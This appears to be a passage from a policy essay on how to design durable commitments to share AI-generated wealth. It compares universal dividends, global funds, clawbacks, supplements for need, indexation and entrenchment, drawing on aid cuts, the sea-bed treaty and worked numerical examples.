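In a country of 340 million people, a leader who needs the support of half the population can offer each supporter only twice the universal payment by excluding everyone else. A leader who needs only a million soldiers, officials and engineers can offer each of them 340 times the universal payment. A universal dividend would then be an expensive way to stay in power. It might still protect dissidents a little, since officials would find it harder to cut off a critic unnoticed if everyone else received the same automatic payment.

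Recipients' loss of political power might not be obvious. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, thinks AI could concentrate power without a coup, according to Qureshi's write-up of a podcast interview. Hadshar doubts that checks and balances designed for human speeds would work against a group with a vast AI workforce. Recipients might therefore keep voting for a dividend after their votes had stopped protecting it.

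### A dividend for the other 96 per cent

People abroad cannot vote against American politicians who exclude them from AI benefits. A dividend for everyone in the United States would leave out about 96 per cent of humanity, including workers whose jobs American AI had replaced. In *The Missing Institution*, Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, describes a global wealth fund that would make regular payments to individuals, who would have a formal claim to them. The money could come from shares in AI companies, national taxes or fees on firms that automate much of their workforce. Payments would begin in the poorest communities and spread as the fund grew. Most respondents in the Global Dialogue survey also favoured this order.

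If $350 billion a year were divided equally among 8.2 billion people, each would get $43. If it went only to the roughly 700 million people who live on less than $2.15 a day, each would get $500. That would raise the income of someone at that line by 64 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent under the universal version.

Neither version would appeal to an American who expected $1,029. Korpi and Palme's argument for broad programmes depends on a programme gaining voters as it gains recipients. A global dividend would add billions of recipients but hardly any voters in the country that pays for it. Garcia-Fuente's finding that programmes expand more easily when they start with the poor is slightly more encouraging. But taxpayers in rich countries would be the last to join, and they would have to support the fund for years before they received anything.

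Yelizarova accepts that governments would find it hard to tax powerful domestic industries, and harder still to make multinational companies pay into a global fund. Yelizarova hopes that a crisis would change governments' incentives, as the Depression and the Second World War did before 44 countries agreed at Bretton Woods in 1944 to create the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

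Foreign aid already sends money to people who cannot vote in the countries that give it. In 2025 it fell by 23.1 per cent in real terms, the largest annual fall on record, according to the OECD (2026). Donors gave $174.3 billion, down from $215.1 billion in 2024. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 per cent in one year. None of the cuts to pensions, child benefits or health insurance in Britain and America described earlier was nearly as fast.

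The poorest countries lost aid despite their need. OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) estimates that direct aid to the least developed countries fell by 25.8 per cent in 2025 and would fall another 10.9 per cent in 2026. It projects that all aid will fall by 6.9 per cent in 2026, on a slightly different measure from the April figures. Spending on malaria control could drop by as much as 59.6 per cent between 2024 and 2026. These cuts are mostly the donors' choice, since aid would have risen by 1.4 per cent in 2026 if they had kept giving the same share of national income.

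Britain cut its foreign aid despite a legal target. In 2015 Parliament required the government to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on aid, but if the government misses the target, the law requires only that a minister explain why. The government cut aid spending to 0.5 per cent in 2021, and in 2025 announced a further cut to 0.3 per cent by 2027.

Aid grew even during the oil shocks of the 1970s and the financial crisis of 2008. The only earlier three-year decline on record ran from 1992 to 1995, after the Cold War ended and rich countries had less reason to compete for allies. Donors still give when they see a direct interest in doing so. Aid to Ukraine, including money from European Union institutions, rose by 18.7 per cent in 2025 to $44.9 billion, more than donor countries gave directly to all the least developed countries combined.

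### Sharing the sea bed before anyone mined it

Aid is usually a gift that donors renew each year, but the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea was meant to give everyone a right. *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, part of the convention, declares the minerals of the deep sea bed "the common heritage of mankind". The promise is universal, but the international authority that shares the financial benefits must do so fairly and with particular regard to the needs of developing countries.

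In April 1982, 130 countries voted for the convention and four voted against, including the United States. President Reagan refused to sign it because of the mining rules. Other industrial countries also stayed out, and governments later rewrote the rules to bring them in. The United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) removed most of the specific duties.

| Duty in the 1982 convention | After 1994 |
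|---|---|
| Member countries help finance the first mine of the Enterprise, an international mining company | No duty to finance it |
| Miners must make technology available to the Enterprise and developing countries | Buyers seek it on the open market or through joint ventures |
| Limits on production protect countries that mine the same metals on land | No production limits, but a fund to help developing countries that suffer serious losses |
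| Miners pay a $1 million annual fee and charges at stated rates | The Authority sets the fee and charges later, at rates similar to those for mining on land |
| The Authority shares the benefits fairly | Unchanged |

The general promise survived, but it lost the figures that would have let anyone measure a cut. The countries with mining companies weakened it before there were any profits, whereas the usual account of time-inconsistency suggests they would have waited until profits arrived. They could already see what the rules would cost and could refuse to join. Developing countries had won the vote, but they needed the industrial countries' money and technology.

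Supporters of the 1994 agreement can argue that getting the miners to join was worth accepting a more modest promise. The International Seabed Authority now has 171 member countries plus the European Union, though not the United States. But the benefits remain hypothetical. Jaeckel (2016) judged the system not yet ready to share them. According to the Authority's *A collective vision of a shared future*, its finance committee took up the sharing rules in 2018, has considered three formulas for dividing royalties, and is also working on a fund that would invest in ocean research and training instead. RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, the Authority had not authorised any commercial mining and talks on the mining rules were due to continue into 2027.

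In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to help firms mine the international sea bed under American law, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) explains. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, then applied for an American permit through its US subsidiary. It expects a decision by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). If it starts mining under that permit, the first profits from humanity's common heritage could go to a company operating outside the system meant to share them.

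### What could stand in for a vote

The sea-bed treaty was weak because the countries that mattered most could stay out of it. A treaty on AI profits would have the same problem if the United States or China refused to join. It would work better if the paying countries also needed something from the recipients.

Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries have paid since 1991 into a fund that helps developing countries replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Donors have renewed the fund every three years, and they agreed on a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026. If they stopped paying, developing countries might use more of these chemicals, which would also harm people in the donor countries.

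AI might create similar bargains. *Sam Manning on Benefits Sharing in the Context of AI* (Frazier, Manning and Patja, 2024) discusses three things countries could share: the resources needed to build AI, access to finished models, and money. Countries with a lead in AI have security reasons to withhold the first two. But they may need other governments to agree to safety rules, and could offer a share of the gains in return. Such a bargain, however, rewards countries that have something to withhold. Chile has minerals and Taiwan makes chips, while Malawi has much less to offer and much greater need.

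A commitment would depend less on continuing goodwill if the assets were handed over in advance. In 1987 Australia, New Zealand and Britain helped set up a trust fund for Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 10,000 people, with roughly A$27 million. The fund invests abroad, and contributions and returns have since raised its value to around A$200 million. A later Australian government can refuse to add money, but the yearly payments don't need its approval. But Tuvalu is so small that its fund cost the donors very little, and a fund for hundreds of millions of people would be much more tempting to seize.

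The country where a trust keeps its assets can block access to them. In August 2021, within days of the Taliban taking Kabul, the United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank held in New York. Even if a global AI trust had trustees in Switzerland or Singapore, Congress could tax or dilute any shares it owned in American companies, or stop the dividends from leaving the country.

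## How a commitment could be designed to keep its supporters

No rule can stop a determined government from seizing a fund within its reach. But most of the benefits that shrank did so quietly, because their thresholds were frozen, they weren't renewed or parents didn't fill in a form. Better design can make those losses less likely, though most protections cost money or make mistakes harder to fix.

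### One net income, two sets of accounts

Suppose a government pays everyone $1,000 a year and adds a 2 per cent surtax on income between $50,000 and $100,000. Someone on $75,000 pays 2 per cent of $25,000, or $500, and keeps half the payment. Anyone on $100,000 or more pays back the full $1,000. The government could instead offer a $1,000 benefit and withdraw 2 cents of it for every dollar a person earns above $50,000.

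| Income | Universal payment | Surtax | Net gain | Benefit under the means test |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $30,000 | $1,000 | 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $75,000 | $1,000 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| $100,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $250,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0 | 0 |

A universal payment and a targeted one can leave each person with the same income and the same reward for earning an extra dollar. More generally, a flat tax becomes progressive once the government adds an equal payment for everyone, as *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) notes. With a 10 per cent tax and a $5,000 payment, a person on $50,000 pays nothing on balance, while a person on $500,000 pays 9 per cent.

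The universal scheme looks more expensive in a budget even when the two schemes have the same net cost. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 50 earn less than $50,000, 30 are spread evenly between $50,000 and $100,000, and 20 earn more than $100,000. The universal scheme spends $100,000 and collects $35,000 in surtax, for a net cost of $65,000. The means-tested scheme spends $65,000 and collects no surtax.

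In return, the universal version reaches more of the people it is for. Universal schemes miss fewer than 10 per cent of their intended recipients, according to an article on the Nigerian site Intervention. The article also quotes Olivier De Schutter, the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, on the shame of having to prove that one is poor enough. Means tests also often use last year's income, so they can miss people who have recently lost a job.

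Taxing a benefit back from high earners in a clumsy way can undo some of the support gained by paying it to everyone. When Britain began doing this with child benefit, parents could avoid the charge by stopping the payments, and hundreds of thousands of families did.

The effect on support is harder to judge. Someone earning $150,000 gains nothing from either scheme. But they would lose $1,000 a year if a later government abolished the universal payment and kept the surtax, and nothing if it abolished the means-tested benefit. So well-paid people have some reason to defend the universal payment, but a better reason to campaign against the surtax. A clawback therefore broadens support only if people notice the payment more than the tax, and Britain's winter fuel compromise is too recent to show whether they do.

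### Extra help inside a programme for everyone

Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, proposed a different mixture around 1990. Her "targeting within universalism" means giving poorer people extra benefits inside a programme that also serves the middle class. *Sustainable Social Policy*, in The American Prospect, sets out her case. Its main example is Social Security, which raised everyone's pension but raised the poorest workers' most, a strategy that the political scientist Hugh Heclo called "helping the poor by not talking about them". Between 1965 and 1975, the pension of a married man who had earned the average wage rose from 50 to about 67 per cent of his pay, while the pension of one who had earned the minimum wage rose from 67 to 92 per cent.

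Skocpol also describes a programme that lost its most popular recipients. In the 1910s most American states began paying small pensions to poor mothers, mainly widows, and in 1935 the federal government took on part of the cost. In 1939 Congress moved the widows of insured workers into Social Security. The mothers who remained were poorer and more often unmarried, and their programme became the cash welfare that Congress cut deeply in the 1990s. An AI supplement would be at similar risk if a government could move its most popular recipients to another programme.

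Skocpol thought benefits for the poor alone were very unlikely to regain favour. Greenstein documents the later growth of Medicaid and food stamps, which counts against that forecast. The mixed design may still protect cash benefits better than a separate programme for the poor would.

The extra help can reach poor people without a means test. Jacques and Noël find that the Nordic countries and Belgium combine broad programmes with benefits that favour the poor, mainly because they spend generously on adults below pension age. Unemployed people, young families and disabled people tend to have low incomes, so benefits for these groups reach many of the poor. Jacques and Noël conclude that this approach redistributes income at a lower cost than the broad systems of Austria and France.

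An AI fund with $1,000 to spend per person could pay everyone $700 and use the remaining money to pay a $1,500 supplement to the fifth of people in greatest need, for a total of $2,200 each. The other four-fifths would each get $300 less than under an equal split. If they thought only of this year's payment, they would vote to drop the supplement. They have more reason to keep it if it covers job loss, disability or young children, because many of them can expect to need it at some point.

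The law could also define the supplement as a multiple of the basic payment, here a little over twice. A finance minister could then freeze the supplement only by freezing everyone's payment. But in a bad year the government couldn't protect the neediest by cutting only the basic payment.

### What the payment should follow

If incomes grow by 10 per cent a year, a fixed dividend loses half its value relative to incomes in about seven years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.1 = 7.3) and 85 per cent in 20 years. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, warn that a basic income fixed in money would quickly become irrelevant in a growing economy, and examine what governments could tie it to.

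In their model, production needs physical equipment and the thinking that directs it, which can come from people or from AI. As long as some essential tasks need people, workers keep a lasting share of income through wages. Once AI can do every task, thinking becomes abundant, and chips, robots and other equipment become the scarce input. Nearly all income then goes to whoever owns the equipment.

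The choice of index is therefore very important. Suppose a country's income is 100, of which 60 is wages and 40 is income from capital, and it pays a universal benefit costing 4. Real income then grows by 10 per cent a year and reaches 800 after about 22 years, by which time capital's share has risen to 90 per cent.

| The benefit follows | Real value after 22 years | Share of national income |
|---|---:|---:|
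| Nothing, while prices rise 2% a year | 2.6 | 0.3% |
| Prices | 4 | 0.5% |
| Total wages | 5.3 | 0.7% |
| National income | 32 | 4% |
| Income from capital | 72 | 9% |

Social Security and many other pensions rise with prices, which protects retired people from inflation but would give them almost none of the gains from an AI boom. Tying benefits to capital income is the most generous option, but also the one capital owners have most reason to fight. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for a benefit that grows more slowly than their own income.

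Universal basic capital needs no such index, because the dividends on people's shares rise with capital income. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell their shares or accumulate other people's, or the effect on inequality would collapse. Korinek and Lockwood point out that shares also adjust if AI disappoints, since the returns then stay modest. Recipients would bear the risk of low returns, whereas a price-linked benefit would protect them from it.

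### How much AI growth a promise needs

Even a well-indexed promise fails if the government can't fund it. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) estimates how productive automation must become before a government can afford a given transfer. Its main example is $12,000 a year for every American adult, which would cost 11 per cent of national output. The paper assumes that running costs take 60 per cent of the income from automation and that the government captures 14.5 per cent of the rest, roughly the effective US corporate tax rate. On these assumptions, automation would have to be about 5.6 times as productive as today in the tasks it can do. If the government captured a third, 3.2 times would be enough.

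For a transfer that costs a share *b* of output, the requirement at today's capture rate is

5.6 × (*b* / 0.11)^0.66.

Funding a transfer of 5 per cent of output would require automation to be 3.3 times as productive as it is today. A dividend of $1,000 for every American would cost about 1.1 per cent of output and require automation to be only about 1.2 times as productive. Halving the size of a promised transfer lowers the required productivity by 37 per cent, as does doubling the share of income that the government captures.

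Nayebi tests affordability without giving dates, assumes that AI can automate a fixed 42 per cent of tasks, and leaves out any new jobs. The figures still support promising a share of the gains rather than a large fixed sum, because nobody knows when or whether automation will reach 5.6 times today's productivity.

A commitment also depends on collecting the money, and companies may move profits abroad as the public's share rises. As one remedy, Growiec and colleagues discuss basing each company's contribution on its sales within the country. A firm that made a fifth of its sales in Britain would then owe a contribution on a fifth of its value, wherever it had its headquarters.

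### Steady payments from unsteady profits

People can't plan around a dividend that triples one year and nearly vanishes two years later. A fund can steady its payments by putting all its income into a reserve and paying out a quarter of the reserve each year. The example below uses invented figures and starts with 240 in reserve.

| Year | Income received | Paid out | Left in reserve |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
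| 1 | 40 | 70 | 210 |
| 2 | 160 | 93 | 278 |
| 3 | 100 | 94 | 283 |
| 4 | 20 | 76 | 227 |
| 5 | 80 | 77 | 230 |

Income varies eightfold, but the highest payment is only about a third larger than the lowest. For the rule to work well, the fund must first build up a reserve worth three years of average income. Politicians can see this reserve, and a finance minister with a deficit may find it hard to explain why 283 is unspent.

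Singapore uses forecasts to smooth its payments. Nayebi describes a rule that lets the government spend up to half of the expected long-run returns on its invested reserves, so the rest can keep the fund growing. With a $1 trillion fund and an expected return of 4 per cent, the government could spend $20 billion a year, whatever the markets did that year. But a government that wanted more money could raise its forecast, so someone independent has to check it.

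### Payments before the windfall

A small dividend paid before the windfall would give people a reason to defend the scheme from the start and a figure to measure later cuts against. It would also force the government to build a working list of bank accounts. The unclaimed Trump Accounts show why payment should be automatic, but automatic systems miss people too. In 2020 the US tax authority sent most pandemic payments using tax and benefit records, and millions of very poor people who appeared in neither had to register to be paid.

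A commitment would have little money to share at first. A bill that three House Democrats introduced in August 2026 would tax either the value of large AI companies' tokens or their revenue from AI services, whichever raised more. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports starting rates of 2 per cent on tokens and 3 per cent on revenue. If that revenue were $300 billion, a 3 per cent tax would raise $9 billion, or about $26 for each American. Hardly anyone would write to Congress to defend a payment that small. The same money would give $2,500 to each of the roughly 3.6 million babies born in a year, which their parents would notice, but most voters would receive nothing.

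A token tax may work better as early funding than as a permanent source of money. Growiec and colleagues expect the share of income that goes to AI software to shrink in the long run, as equipment becomes the scarce input. They would rely instead on taxes on capital or public ownership of some of it. They also discuss a proposal to auction permits for building robots and computing capacity and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would have to buy the permits before building anything, so the public would get its money early.

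Under the House bill, tax rates would rise automatically with unemployment above 5 per cent, and the money would create jobs in fields such as construction and care. Nobody would have to prove that AI took a particular job. But people count as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Suppose a workforce of 100 million has 5 million unemployed, and AI displaces another 4 million. Unemployment rises from 5 to 9 per cent if they all look for new jobs, but only to 5.2 per cent if they all give up, in which case the tax hardly changes.

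Bores would also track the share of people in the labour force, which would capture those who stop looking for work. That share also falls as a population ages, so a government would need to adjust for age. OpenAI's April proposals included fast-response safety-net programmes, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). *Policy Analysis*, a critique, objects that the company did not specify who would define the displacement measures that trigger these programmes. Whoever defines the measures controls the benefit, so an official statistics agency would be a safer choice than a minister or an AI company.

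A trigger could raise an existing payment instead of starting a new one. The scheme would then have recipients in good years as well as bad ones, but it would also send small sums to people who don't yet need them.

### Protecting the payout as well as the fund

Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the Permanent Fund but leaves the dividend to the legislature. To protect a payout, a law has to require it and provide the money every year unless legislators vote to stop it.

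Including everyone cannot replace that authority, as Skocpol's history shows. In 1921 Congress began funding health education for mothers and babies, open to every family. By 1929 the agency that ran the programme could claim that its advice had helped half the babies born in the country, and women's organisations lobbied hard to keep it. But the programme depended on annual funding, doctors' associations wanted the work for themselves, and Congress let it lapse.

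In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz argue that if the government's stake in AI companies rests on a private contract, the current administration or the next could unwind it. Senator Sanders adopted their idea for a tax payable in shares. They prefer a statute with an independent commission modelled on the Federal Reserve. A statute is harder to undo than a deal between officials and executives, but the one Sanders proposes would still leave the payments to Congress. A company's own pledge needs something more basic, a named party with the right to sue.

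Shareholders might also want some entrenchment. Korinek and Lockwood explain that a surprise tax on existing capital does little economic harm in theory, because the investment has already happened. But a government that has taken half of a company once can't easily convince investors that it won't do so again, so they may invest less. A binding ban on a second levy would reassure them and give them a reason to defend the law that contained it.

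The case against entrenchment is that the first version of a formula is often wrong. In 1972 Congress linked Social Security to prices with a formula that compensated future pensioners twice for inflation. High inflation threatened to make the program unaffordable, and Congress corrected the formula in 1977. If the formula had been in the constitution, correcting it would have required the approval of two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states. An AI dividend would depend on much less certain forecasts than a pension does. Entrenching it could also take money from better public uses, because in a crisis legislators would have to cut spending on schools and hospitals that had no such protection.

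A reasonable compromise would entrench the parts least likely to need correction, such as equal treatment of recipients and the rule that payments continue by default. Legislators could still change the rate, but only with two votes, one before an election and one after, so that voters had a chance to object. In an emergency they could cut the payment at once, but the cut would expire after a year unless they renewed it. Supporters of the cut would therefore have to win a vote to keep it, whereas supporters of the 2021 expansion of the Child Tax Credit had to win a vote to keep the benefit.

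As a different safeguard, Singapore requires its government to get the elected president's consent before spending reserves that earlier governments built up. Presidents gave it during the financial crisis and the pandemic. Requiring two approvals can therefore still allow spending when it is needed, though it offers little protection if the same party controls both.

### Four designs compared

Suppose an AI fund or tax provides $100,000 a year to the town of 100 people. A flat dividend pays everyone $1,000. If the town also claws money back through a surtax of about 3.1 per cent on income between $50,000 and $100,000, and adds it to the pot, it can pay everyone about $1,540. Everyone who earns less than about $67,500, roughly 60 of the 100 people, then does better than under the flat dividend.

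If people voted only in their narrow self-interest, the clawback would beat the flat dividend. The supplement and the insurance would both need votes from people who don't qualify yet but fear they might someday.

| Design | What $1,000 per person buys | Who pays | Likely defenders | Easiest way to cut it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat dividend | $1,000 each | AI companies' shareholders, through a public fund | Nearly everyone a little; people on low incomes most | Leave the sum unindexed, or divert part of the payout to other spending |
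| Flat dividend with clawback | About $1,540 each, before the surtax | AI shareholders, plus people earning over $50,000 | Low and middle earners | Freeze the surtax threshold while incomes rise |
| Insurance for displaced workers | $20,000 each, if 5 in 100 qualify | AI companies through a token or revenue tax, and their customers through higher prices | Workers who fear for their jobs, unions and training colleges | Shorten the benefit or demand more proof once hiring recovers |
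| Broad dividend with a supplement for need | $700 each, and $2,200 for the neediest fifth | AI companies' shareholders, through a public fund | Nearly everyone for the basic part; families, disabled people and their organisations for the supplement | Move the supplement into a separate programme, then freeze it |
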